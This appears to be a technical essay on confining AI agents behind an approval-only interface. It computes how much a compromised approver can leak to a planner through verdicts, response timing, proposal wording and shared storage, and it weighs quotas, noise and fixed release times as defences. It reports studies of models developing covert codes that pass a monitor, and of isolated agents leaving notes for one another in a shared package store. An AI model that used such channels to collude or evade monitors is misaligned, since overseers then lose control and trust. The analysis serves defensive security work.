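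A language model's cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. If two subsystems share a cache, a request that runs unusually fast suggests that the other subsystem recently processed the same text. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) lists shared caches among the known ways to leak prompts, usually to someone on the same hardware. In the paper's own attack, a compromised component writes secret data into a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and an authorised recorder saves them and carries them out. Someone far from the original machine can then decode the recording. Gligor had noted a similar gap in SCOMP, whose designers left the code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring out of the formal specification because they considered it irrelevant to security.

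Communicating through shared storage takes no such ingenuity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and later in the names of its directories. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the agents left the early notes without exploiting a security flaw, using credentials they had received for installing software. A matrix drawn up beforehand would have needed a row for the package store, with an M and an R for every agent.

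### What approved actions reveal

People outside the company may also see the traces that actions leave. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested what a website's owner can learn from an AI agent that visits the site. In one experiment, the site offered four references, only one of which matched the agent's private task, and asked the agent to signal its interest in one of six ways. The researchers guessed the task from the requests that reached the site. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

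| What the site's owner observed | Trials with a visible signal | Correct guesses among those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Which reference the agent opened | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether a request arrived | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Number of requests | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Amount of data fetched | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| Delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% |

The simplest signal, which needed only one request, worked best. Liang and colleagues asked a series of such questions and reconstructed the concepts in users' queries with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean they had found every concept and added no wrong ones. Four existing defences changed the scores by less than 0.03. One was FIDES, whose labels do not cover inferences from an agent's choice of action.

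Their own defence has the agent fetch the same set of pages for every task and then choose among them privately. This cut the score to 0.39, a large improvement that still leaves a leak. A warehouse can't easily do the same, because moving pallets unnecessarily is expensive. The company could delay the planner's view of the stock, but the planner has to see the stock eventually to manage it. This row of the matrix will therefore stay open, and any limit has to include it.

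### The proposal text

The proposal text can carry more information than any other path. At 1,000 characters per proposal, it sends the approver 4 million bits a day, while the answers return 500. The text can contain secrets, arguments, or an agreed code for what the next "reject" will mean.

A filter that checks what the text says may not help. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) told one model, the sender, which of four network connections was malicious, and instructed it to keep this secret while summarising a public report. A second model, the receiver, read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was right, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had chosen. The models started with no shared code. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents got the secret across 98.8% of the time, and a monitor that read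 every summary passed all the final ones. In a simpler game without a monitor, the sender picked one of four ready-made summaries and never saw the receiver's guess. One bit of feedback, right or wrong, was still enough for Sol pairs to reach 95%. That bit is much like an approval, so an approval-only interface could supply the feedback two such models need to develop a code.

Not every model managed this. With Sol still as the receiver, GPT-5.6 Luna's messages did no better than chance, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The receiver also needed its memory of earlier rounds. It scored 26.2% without any history, about the same as guessing, and 95.6% with only the latest eight rounds. An approver that starts afresh with each proposal is therefore much harder to reach this way, but it can still be reached because two copies of one model can share expectations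 from the start. When Dineen and colleagues used weather descriptions as the messages and assigned the secrets in the order that Sol favours, a fresh copy of Sol identified every secret before any practice.

The company could go further and replace free text with a form. If a proposal names one of 1,000 products, one of 8 warehouses to take it from, one of 7 to send it to, one of 100 quantities and one of 30 dates, there are 168 million possible proposals. That is about 27 bits, down from 8,000. But the approver would no longer learn that a warehouse's roof is leaking, which may be the reason for the move, and 27 bits are still plenty for asking about the audits one warehouse at a time.

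When Anthropic tested how much Claude Code's checker should see, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. Hiding the user's messages too led to the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions users had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose still missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, so more context about the action would probably not have helped much.

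Removed text can also come back when Claude Code passes a task to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, which the checker treats as trusted. Anthropic therefore added a check at the handover, when the checker can still identify the instructions as coming from an agent.

### One approval for one action

If the approver says yes to "reorganise the northern warehouses", someone else decides later which pallets move. The approver never reviews those choices, which can carry a message to anyone who sees the stock. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, recommends tying each approval to one exact effect. The software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the complete proposal that changes if anyone alters a character. The approval contains this digest, an expiry time (15 minutes in the slides' example) and a number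 that works only once. Just before acting, the actor recomputes the digest and checks that the circumstances haven't changed.

This prevents the planner from editing a proposal after approval or using the same approval twice. For the same reason, Anthropic's checker treats a chain of commands as one action and evaluates any program that the agent writes to a file and runs.

Making plans more exact can weaken confinement, because the planner may get more answers. If the company splits one vague plan into 40 exact moves, the planner gets 40 answers, which could in principle reveal 40 bits. Submitting all 40 moves together for a single verdict keeps the precision and returns one bit, but one bad move then causes the other 39 to be rejected too. The slides also suggest that a blocked action should return the reason and a snapshot of what had changed. An approval-only design would have to send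 that report to a person instead of the planner.

### Harmless paths that leak together

Crossing off every matrix row that tells the planner nothing by itself is unsafe, as Browne (1994) shows with a small example in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*. A system takes in two secret bits and puts out three public bits at each clock tick. The public bits are random, but the secret bits affect their probabilities.

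When both secret bits are 0, each of the outputs 001, 010, 100 and 111 has probability 11/56, and each of the other four has probability 3/56. Someone who sees only the first two public bits will see 00 whenever the output is 000 or 001, which happens with probability $\frac{3}{56}+\frac{11}{56}=\frac14$. The other three pairs also come to one quarter, and so does every pair for every other setting of the secret bits. Any one or two of the outputs therefore have zero capacity. All three together do not, because the chance of an odd number of ones depends on the secret:

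| Secret bits | Chance of an odd number of ones |
|---|---|
| 00 | 44/56, or 79% |
| 01 | 20/72, or 28% |
| 10 | 12/16, or 75% |
| 11 | 28/32, or 87.5% |

A sender who switches between 01 and 11 can transmit about 0.29 bits per tick.

The approver could do better by combining two rows of the matrix. It tosses a coin, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and writes a long log entry for heads or a short one for tails. It then returns two answers in their original order if the coin matches the secret bit, and in reverse order if it doesn't. The length of the log entry and the order of the answers are each random on their own, but a planner that sees both learns the bit with certainty.

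Browne imagines two analysts listing the channels in the three-output system. One writes a long list that omits the second output, and the other writes a shorter list that covers all three. Only the shorter list is complete, meaning that its channels together carry everything the system leaks. The company should likewise keep every row that the approver can affect and the planner can see, and treat those rows together as a single output when it sets a limit.

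### The channels AgenticOS leaves open

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Tencent, proposes an operating system for AI agents. An agent can't open files or network connections itself. It submits a structured request, and a component called the Logic Shutter decides whether the request fits the task the agent declared at the start. The system also checks how permitted requests combine, since an agent could fetch a document, summarise it and send the summary out without any one step looking wrong.

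Zhao and colleagues list four channels that remain. An agent can signal by varying the time between requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a request at all, or which of several legitimate summaries, wordings or orderings it chooses. They would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, impose templates and limit rates. They concede that this can't eliminate covert channels, and aim to leave only slow ones that people can model and monitor.

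The AgenticOS paper describes a conceptual architecture and measures none of the four channels, so the hope it expresses that the remaining leaks would be hard to exploit in practice is untested. That hope looks optimistic for the channel created by the choice of wording. The Sol agents in Dineen and colleagues' experiment sent nearly 2 bits per summary, and at that rate two summaries would be enough to identify the next audit.

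The list may also omit some paths. AgenticOS gives agents one function that reports their remaining resource budget and another that reports the time. If several agents share a budget, the first function recreates the disk quota channel. Giving each agent a separate budget would close that channel. The second function provides the clock that Kemmerer's timing channels require.

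## Counting the information in a stream of approvals

Suppose the company closes every path it can, and a gateway releases each answer a fixed time after the proposal arrives. The planner can still see the warehouse stock, but if each approval permits one exact action, the stock reveals nothing beyond the answers. The planner then learns only a sequence of approvals and rejections, so the number of possible sequences limits how much it can learn.

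### One bit per decision

One decision has two possible histories, two decisions have four, and $T$ decisions have $2^T$. The planner can choose each proposal after seeing the earlier answers, but each answer still has only two possible values, so there are at most $2^T$ histories. In the example, a day's 500 decisions allow $2^{500}$ histories, a number with 151 digits.

The same limit in bits, for a secret $S$ and answers $A_1,\dots,A_T$, is

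$$I(S;A_1,\dots,A_T)\;\le\;H(A_1,\dots,A_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t)\;\le\;T$$

Like a single answer, a sequence of answers reveals no more information than its entropy, which is at most the sum of the entropies of the individual answers. This limit gives the earlier estimates of about 6 hours for the key and 9 minutes for the audit.

An approver can reach the limit only by rejecting half of all proposals. That would be 250 rejections a day instead of the usual 25, and somebody would probably notice. A company that watches the rejection rate can therefore rely on a lower limit.

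### Holding rejections to 5%

If the approver rejects proposal $t$ with probability $p_t$, its answer has entropy $H(p_t)$. Because $H$ is concave, varying the probability between answers never gives a higher average entropy than holding it at its average. With an average rejection probability of 5%, the answers therefore carry at most $H(0.05) \approx 0.286$ bits each on average, or about 143 bits a day. Sending the key now takes at least 447 answers, or about 21 and a half hours, so a compromised approver can still send it within a day.

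Limiting how often an approver can reject proposals helps less than one might expect, because each rejection carries more information when rejections are rare. An approver that seldom rejects can still signal through which proposals it rejects.

| Rejection rate | Bits per answer | Bits per day | Bits per rejection | Time to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 2 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 0.286 | 143 | 5.7 | 21.5 hours |
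| 1% | 0.081 | 40 | 8.1 | 3.2 days |

The 5% limit does almost nothing to protect the audit secret. If the company checks the rejection rate once a day, the approver can use up to three of its 25 rejections on the first three answers and behave normally afterward, so the secret still lasts only 9 minutes. Dividing 3 bits by 0.286 bits per answer gives 11 answers, or half an hour, which overestimates how long the secret would last.

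### Commit and abort votes in a secure database

The closest historical case comes from military databases. In *Analysis of a Storage Channel in the Two-Phase Commit Protocol*, Costich and Moskowitz (1991) studied a system that kept a separate database for each security level. The higher databases held copies of the lower data, so a change to a low item had to reach every copy. The system asked each database with a copy to vote "commit" or "abort", and made the change only if all of them voted to commit.

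Moskowitz and Kang summarise a simplified version in which Low, a user with low clearance, requests an update. High, a user with high clearance who wants to send Low a secret, votes on the request along with $n$ other users. A trusted front end collects the votes and tells Low only the outcome, not how each user voted. In an approval-only interface, Low would be the proposer, High a compromised approver, and the others honest approvers who each have a veto.

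High sends a 1 by voting to abort, which always works because a single abort blocks the update. High sends a 0 by voting to commit, but Low sees a commit only if all $n$ other voters also vote to commit. If each of them independently aborts with probability $p$, Low sees the commit with probability $s=(1-p)^n$.

| High's vote | Low sees a commit | Low sees an abort |
|---|---|---|
| Commit (0) | $s$ | $1-s$ |
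| Abort (1) | 0 | 1 |

Engineers call this a Z-channel, because a diagram of it has two horizontal arrows joined by a diagonal. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, reproduce the information theorist Solomon Golomb's formula for its mutual information. If High votes to commit a fraction $u$ of the time, Low sees a commit with probability $us$, and each vote conveys

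$$I=H(us)-u\,H(s)$$

Maximising this over $u$ gives the capacity:

$$C=\log_2\!\left(1+2^{-H(s)/s}\right)$$

With no noise, $s=1$ and the capacity is 1 bit. With 13 other voters who each abort 5% of the time, $s=0.95^{13}\approx0.51$ and the capacity is about 0.33 bits. High sends the most information through this channel by voting to commit about 40% of the time.

A system could deliberately raise $p$ to drown out the signal, but honest users would then wait longer. When nobody is cheating, all $n+2$ users, including Low and High, abort with probability $p$. An update therefore needs $1/(1-p)^{n+2}$ tries on average. Moskowitz and Kang plot both quantities for 13 other voters, and the formulas give these values:

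| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity, bits per vote | Tries per commit | Capacity × tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 28 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 211 | 1.09 |

Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the capacity by a factor of 11 but makes an honest user wait 13 times as long. The last column shows how much could leak in the time it takes to complete one update. Some noise reduces this amount by about a quarter, but more noise raises it again, and at $p = 0.3$ it is higher than with no noise. Heavy noise therefore increases the total that could leak from a system with a fixed amount of work.

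The company would get similar results by adding 13 honest approvers, each with a veto and a 5% chance of rejecting a good proposal. The compromised approver could still send 166 bits a day, enough for the key. If each approver rejected 20% of good proposals, the leak would drop to 15 bits a day, but only about 22 of 500 good proposals would be approved.

The noise also affects only High's votes to commit, which other voters can turn into aborts. Nobody can override High's vote to abort, so a commit proves that High voted to commit, and a plan triggered by an approval will never start by mistake.

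### The same leak without a traitor

Costich and Moskowitz's channel requires a High that leaks deliberately. Sheff, Magrino and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling*, found that ordinary programs can leak in the same way by accident, through what they call abort channels. In their example, a hospital employee runs a program that checks whether each patient has HIV and, if so, reads the patient's address. A second employee, who may see addresses but not diagnoses, tries to update the same addresses. The two programs can collide only over a patient who has HIV, so when the database aborts an update because of a collision, the second employee can infer the diagnosis.

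Sheff and colleagues ran this attack for 90 minutes against the record of one HIV-positive patient, with a simulated network delay of 100 milliseconds. The second employee's program received an abort about every 20 seconds. Each attempted transaction leaks at most 1 bit, but large databases can schedule more than 100 million transactions a second, so the total leak could be very large.

Sheff and colleagues made the first program read every patient's address, whatever the diagnosis, and used a new commit protocol that handles a transaction in stages. Aborts then became equally likely whether or not the patient had HIV. This is better than adding noise because it removes the link between the secret and the answer, while noise only weakens it. But they also proved that no protocol can securely schedule every set of transactions, even when each transaction is secure by itself, so the link can't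 always be removed. The company has the same difficulty with the audit schedule, which its approver needs to use.

### Drawing a long text out of yes and no

A planner that chooses its questions well can extract much more than isolated facts. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano imagines a brilliant but hostile AI, a "genie", behind a filter. The questioner sets a problem whose solution a program can check, such as finding a proof of a theorem. The genie gives its solution to the filter, which reports only whether the solution passed, always after exactly ten minutes.

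The questioner can still obtain the whole proof. Suppose the shortest proof, written in binary, is 1011. The questioner asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and gets "no" each time, then asks about length 4 and gets "yes". The questioner then asks whether a proof of length 4 begins with 0. The answer is "no", so the proof begins with 1. The next three questions are whether one begins with 10, 100 and 1010, and the answers are "yes", "no" and "no", which leaves 1011. This took four questions for the length and four for the digits, and a proof of any length takes two questions per bit.

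Christiano mentions a much faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. A trillion is about $2^{40}$, so repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths finds the length in about 40 questions. The questioner then adds random constraints that rule out more and more of the possible proofs, and uses about 40 more questions to find how many constraints leave exactly one proof.

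Eighty yes-or-no answers have only $2^{80}$ possible histories, far too few to specify an arbitrary string of a trillion digits. So few answers are enough because the filter releases the entire proof at the final step instead of a verdict. Christiano considers this safe only if the genie can think of exactly one message that would pass, since it then has no choice in which to hide a message. The companion post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* explains that an AI with several valid solutions can influence people through the one it provides. If it had 1,024 valid proofs, it could send 10 bits of its own by choosing among them.

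Christiano withdrew the scheme because the argument that the genies would answer honestly had failed. The counting still holds whenever the answers are true, and a well-behaved approver gives true answers. Suppose the company's approver rejects any purchase above a confidential budget, a whole number of dollars up to 1 million. The planner can propose spending \$500,000, then \$250,000 or \$750,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty proposals reveal the budget to the dollar, even though the approver has done exactly what the company asked.

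### Repeated questions to a hidden test set

Statisticians have the same problem with test data. They normally judge a model on examples it has not seen, so that it can't score well by memorising them. But if they use the results to design the next model, information about the hidden examples gradually leaks into the models.

Competitions make this easy to exploit. The website Kaggle publishes examples without their correct labels and scores the labels that participants submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill at the task. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. The kept lists are on average slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

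The attack uses only whether each list scored at least 50%, so a pass-or-fail result would work as well as a score. After $k$ submissions against $n$ hidden labels, the advantage over guessing is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 500 submissions and 4,000 labels, the final list gets about 58% of them right. The attacker has learned nothing about the task, so it would still score 50% on new examples.

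Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from an ordinary analysis, without trying to cheat. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst used the hidden data only to check, pass or fail, whether each attribute's correlation with the label in the training data also appeared there. A classifier built from 500 of the attributes that passed scored over 63% on the hidden data, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

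### What the statisticians proved

Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on this kind of error by counting the possible histories of answers. Suppose that any question chosen in advance has a probability of at most $\beta$ of getting a misleading result. If the analyst chooses the question after receiving $k$ bits of answers, the probability is at most $2^k\beta$. This is because each of the $2^k$ possible histories leads to one question, and the chance that at least one of these questions gets a misleading result is at most the sum of their separate chances.

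If $\beta$ is one in a million, the risk after 10 yes-or-no answers is at most about one in a thousand. After 20 answers, the upper bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

The guarantee lasts much longer if one of the answers is rare. Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure called SparseValidate, which allows $m$ questions in total but stops once $B$ of them have failed. The number of possible histories is then at most

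$$\sum_{j=0}^{B}\binom{m}{j}$$

With 20 questions and at most one failure, there are 21 possible histories, compared with about a million when failures are unlimited. For the company's approver, a hard cap of 25 rejections in 500 answers allows about $2^{140}$ histories, so the planner's chance of guessing a secret can grow by at most that factor in a day. The cap therefore allows about 140 bits, slightly fewer than the 143 allowed by an average rejection rate of 5%, but still more than the key contains.

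Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, also makes informative answers rare. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores can improve only a limited number of times, so the number of possible histories stays small. The largest error after $k$ submissions grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas the error from the attack on Kaggle's method grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle had, so using it would have done honest participants little harm.

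The amount of data needed to answer questions accurately depends heavily on how the answers are produced. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) explains that if the keeper of the data simply reports averages, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by Dwork and colleagues, shows that a better mechanism can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in the size of the dataset.

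That success helps much less with confinement. Such mechanisms use differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single record has much effect on any answer. This works well when the answer is an average over thousands of people and nobody needs any one person's record. The audit schedule is effectively a single record, and noise that hid it would also prevent the approver from using it.

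### Quotas

A quota on answers gives the firmest guarantee, because it holds however the approver and planner behave. Its cost is that the planner can get less work approved. A quota on rejections costs less on an ordinary day, but it has to be very strict before it protects much:

| Rejections allowed in 500 answers | Most that the answers can carry |
|---|---|
| No limit | 500 bits |
| 25 | 140 bits |
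| 5 | 38 bits |
| 1 | 9 bits |

A single rejection can reveal the audit, because the approver can choose which proposal to reject. An honest approver also leaks information efficiently under a quota. With at most three rejections, the planner can find the confidential budget to the dollar in 182 proposals. It raises its offers in large steps until the first rejection, returns to the last approved offer and uses smaller steps until the second, then returns again and moves up a dollar at a time.

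The company also has to decide what happens when the quota runs out. If the gateway approves everything after the 25th rejection, an attacker can submit 25 bad proposals and then a disastrous one. If the gateway stops answering, as SparseValidate does, the planner's legitimate work also stops. Stopping is safer, but it lets anyone who can submit bad proposals shut the system down for the day.

Quotas also fail if the planner can use several identities. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) studies Ladder competitions in which one participant holds many accounts, and its bound on the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The company should therefore count the answers to all its planners together if they can share what they learn. It should also keep counting for as long as the secret stays the same.

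### Added noise

The gateway could add noise by flipping or withholding some answers at random. TU Berlin's *Examples of DMC Capacity* gives the capacity in each case. If the gateway flips each answer with probability $e$, the capacity is $1-H(e)$. If it withholds each answer with probability $e$, the capacity is $1-e$, which is higher for $0<e\le 1/2$ because the receiver knows which answers are missing.

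Neither flipping nor withholding answers is a good trade-off. Flipping 20% of the answers leaves 0.28 bits per answer, or 139 bits a day, which is still enough to leak the key in a day. It also makes 100 of the day's answers wrong, and if 25 proposals deserved rejection, about 5 of them are approved. Withholding 20% of the answers leaves 400 bits a day.

Changing approvals into rejections but never the reverse, as the other voters do in the database, would be safer because it lets no bad proposal through. But if the gateway did this to half of all approvals, the capacity would still be 0.32 bits per answer, or 161 bits a day. The company would lose nearly 240 good proposals a day and still not protect the key.

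A planner can also overcome noise by repeating its questions. If the gateway flips one answer in five, the planner can ask each of its three questions about the audit nine times and take the majority answer. It will then identify the right audit about 94% of the time, and collecting the 27 answers takes less than an hour and a half. The gateway can't prevent this by giving the same noisy answer to identical proposals, because the planner can change the quantity by one pallet and ask again.

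### Fresh instances

Christiano's scheme creates a new genie for every question. The company could similarly start a new copy of the approver for each proposal and delete it afterward. This would at least stop the approver from planning a message that spans several answers.

This doesn't lower the limit on leakage, because every copy reads the same files and the planner can keep track of the message. For example, the planner could request the 17th digit of the key by proposing to move 17 pallets, and a compromised copy could answer without any memory. After 128 such proposals, the planner would have the whole key.

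Fresh instances help statisticians more because these instances replace the hidden data. Dwork and colleagues note that the only known safe approach had previously been to collect a new test set whenever a question depended on earlier answers. The earlier answers could not have revealed the new data, but the amount of data needed grows with every question.

The equivalent for the company is to replace the secret. Changing the key often enough is inconvenient, but the audit schedule is easier to replace. The auditors could drop it and choose a warehouse by lot just before they set out. Until then the approver would have nothing to leak, and the planner could not know which warehouse to empty. However, the auditors could not prepare for a particular warehouse in advance, and its staff would have no notice of the visit.

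## Fixing when the answers arrive

The limit of one bit per answer holds only if the gateway releases every answer a fixed time after its proposal. Without the gateway, the planner can also see how long each answer took. It can tell 1,000 delays apart, each with an approval or a rejection, so one answer has 2,000 possible outcomes and can carry $\log_2 2000\approx 11$ bits.

A compromised approver could then send the choice of next audit in one answer and the key in 12 answers, which would take about 35 minutes. It could send about 5,500 bits a day instead of 500. Watching the rejection rate wouldn't help, because the approver could give the correct verdict on every proposal and still send nearly 10 bits through each delay.

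The delays need not look odd either. *Covert Channels over Network Traffic* (Prendergast, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes the keyboard JitterBug, a device that delays each keystroke very slightly. The receiver divides the gap between keystrokes by 30 milliseconds and reads a remainder below 15 as a 0 and a larger one as a 1. An approver could likewise add at most 10 milliseconds to its natural response time, so that the total contains an even number of the planner's 10-millisecond steps for a 0 and an odd number for a 1.

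### Answers of unequal length

The planner sends a proposal about every three minutes, so a delay of 10 seconds doesn't hold up the next one. If it could send each proposal as soon as it had the previous answer, slow signals would take up time that could be used for fast ones. Shannon worked out the capacity for this case in 1948.

Suppose there is only one possible answer, and it arrives after 1 or 2 ticks of a clock. Let $N(k)$ be the number of different messages that take exactly $k$ ticks. Every message ends with a 1-tick or a 2-tick answer, so

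$$N(k)=N(k-1)+N(k-2)$$

There is 1 message that lasts one tick, and there are 2, 3, 5 and 8 messages that last two, three, four and five ticks. Over long periods the number grows by a constant factor $x$ per tick, and putting $x^k$ into the equation gives $1=x^{-1}+x^{-2}$. The positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so the capacity is $\log_2 1.618\approx0.694$ bits per tick. For signals that take $t_1,\dots,t_n$ ticks, the general rule is

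$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}x^{-t_i}=1,\qquad C=\log_2 x$$

An approval-only interface has two answers. If each can arrive after 1 or 2 ticks, there are four signals, and the equation becomes $2x^{-1}+2x^{-2}=1$. The solution, $x=1+\sqrt3\approx2.73$, gives a capacity of 1.45 bits per tick. If both answers always took exactly 1 tick, the capacity would be 1 bit per tick. Allowing the approver to be slower therefore raises the possible leak by 45%, even though fewer answers get through.

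*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) shows that when only one answer is possible, allowing more possible delays raises the capacity from 0.694 to at most 1 bit per tick. By the same reasoning, two possible answers give at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits per tick, or 158 bits a second with 10-millisecond ticks. At that rate, the planner could get the key in under a second if it weren't limited to 500 proposals a day. The limit lowers the average to about 1 bit every 16 seconds.

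### When the timing is noisy

Delays also depend on what else the computer is doing. Moskowitz and colleagues analysed this for two programs that share a processor. The low-clearance program's job takes 1 tick if the high-clearance program leaves the processor idle, and 2 ticks if the high-clearance program also submits a job. Sometimes an uninvolved third program submits a job too, which turns an intended 1-tick signal into a 2-tick one. The result is a timed Z-channel, which works like the channel in the database votes except that its signals differ in length.

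If a fast signal arrives after $t_1$ ticks with probability $p$, and otherwise arrives after $t_2$ ticks like a slow one, the capacity is $\log_2 x$, where $x$ is the positive solution of

$$x^{-t_2}+p\,q^{q/p}\,x^{-t_1}=1,\qquad q=1-p$$

Without noise, this is Shannon's equation. For delays of 1 and 2 ticks, the capacity falls from 0.694 bits per tick to 0.49 if other work slows one fast signal in ten, and to 0.18 if it slows half of them. Even if it slows nine in ten, the capacity is 0.03 bits per tick, or nearly 3 bits a second with 10-millisecond ticks. The formula assumes that there are only two delays and that interference is equally likely each time, whatever happened before. It therefore does not cover an approver that can choose among 1,000 delays, and Moskowitz and colleagues found the problem much harder with more than two.

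Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, studied a sender that chooses when to put packets into a queue. A server handles them one at a time and takes a random time over each, and the receiver sees only when they leave. The approver's answers would form such a queue if they all passed through a gateway whose speed varied. If the server can handle $\mu$ packets a second on average, and the sender submits $\lambda$ a second, the capacity for exponentially distributed service times is

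$$C(\lambda)=\lambda\ln\frac{\mu}{\lambda}$$

The unit is nats per second, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. A sender that submits packets too slowly wastes time, and one that submits them too fast builds up a queue, after which the gaps between departures depend only on the server's service times. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the best rate as $\mu/e$ packets per second, which yields $\mu/e$ nats per second, or 0.53 bits per average service time. If the gateway took 1 second on average, an approver that approved everything could still send about one bit every two seconds.

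Among servers with the same average service time, those with exponential service times let the least information through, so a company that doesn't know how its gateway's delays vary should treat 0.53 bits as the least that could leak. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, proved that some information still gets through when the server deliberately adds delays to jam the signal. Anantharam and Verdú also proved that with exponential service times the sender gains nothing by seeing when its packets leave. However, *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) reports that the sender does gain from this when the server always finishes within a fixed time, as a gateway with a time limit would.

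Each answer carries information in its verdict as well as its timing. Anantharam and Verdú (1994), in an earlier paper also titled *Bits through queues*, showed that a queue of one-bit packets can carry more bits per second than it can serve packets. For exponential service times, adding 1 bit per packet to the formula gives a maximum of about 1.06 bits per average service time. The excess is small because this calculation lets the sender submit packets almost as fast as the server can handle them. When answers are rare, as in the example, the timing can carry far more information than the verdicts.

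Prendergast advises against relying on noise known only from measurement, since an attacker along the route could make the channel look noisy while receiving a clean signal. It is safer to assume the channel has no noise.

### Sending no answer back

The strictest remedy is to give the planner no reply. Kang and Moskowitz describe two ways to do this between computers with different clearances. In a blind write-up, the lower system writes a message into the higher one's memory and gets no acknowledgement. In a read-down, the higher system collects the message from the lower one's memory without leaving a sign. The acknowledgement channel then has no capacity, but the sender cannot detect whether a message arrived or the receiver has crashed, so it may delete a message that the receiver has not read.

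In the example, the approver would send its answers only to the actor. The planner could still see when pallets moved, so the actor would have to carry out the approved moves at a set time, perhaps overnight. In the morning, the planner could work out the verdicts from the stock, but not how long each had taken. This could work for a planner that submits a whole day's moves together, but not for one that needs each result before it can propose the next step.

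### Releasing every answer at a fixed time

The filter in Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* uses fixed release. It always reports after ten minutes, so the timing of its report doesn't reveal whether the genie took one second or nine minutes. The filter ignores anything the genie sends after that deadline.

In the example, the gateway would release every answer 10 seconds after its proposal. That restores the limit of one bit per answer, however the approver behaves. If the planner waited for each answer before doing anything else, it would spend 83 minutes a day waiting.

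The gateway has to count the 10 seconds from each proposal. Releasing answers at the next tick of a regular clock is weaker, because the approver can still choose which tick. If each proposal arrives just as the clock ticks, a coarser clock has this effect:

| Time between release points | Possible delays | Bits per answer, with the verdict | Answers needed to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 | 11.0 | 12 |
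| 100 milliseconds | 100 | 7.6 | 17 |
| 1 second | 10 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 2.0 | 64 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1.0 | 128 |

Making the clock 100 times coarser, from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, removes only about 60% of the leak. In Prendergast's example, a busier link sends 100 packets a second and the clock is precise to 1 millisecond, so timing could carry 332 bits a second. Releasing packets only every 10 milliseconds cuts that to 100 bits a second, because the receiver then learns only whether a packet came at each tick.

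Random delays work less well than a fixed release time. Suppose the gateway adds an exponentially distributed delay that averages 10 seconds. An approver that answers at once half the time, and otherwise picks a delay between 0 and 10 seconds, can still send about 0.28 bits per answer through timing alone. That is 139 bits a day, which is enough for the key. The planner also waits longer on average than if the gateway released every answer at exactly 10 seconds.

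The main difficulty with a fixed time is that it has to be long enough for the slowest case. Wei, Harris and colleagues accept in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that padding every run to its worst-case length closes the channel in theory, but they find the overhead enormous for programs such as browsers and databases. An approver is easier to pad because the company can limit how much text the model writes before it must decide. The company still has to measure whether a real system keeps to its release times, as Cock, Ge and colleagues found when they tested a similar defence on an operating system kernel.

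### When the approver misses the deadline

If the approver hasn't finished after 10 seconds, the gateway still has to send something. Sending the answer whenever it is ready would reopen the timing channel. A separate "timeout" message would raise the limit to $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Approving by default would reward a planner for writing proposals that take a long time to read.

If a verdict is late, it is best for the gateway to send an ordinary rejection at 10 seconds, as with other failures, and discard the verdict when it arrives. A compromised approver can then reject a proposal by stalling, but it could already reject it outright, so the limit stays at 1 bit. The gateway should also stop the unfinished work, or one slow decision could delay the next and cause a second rejection.

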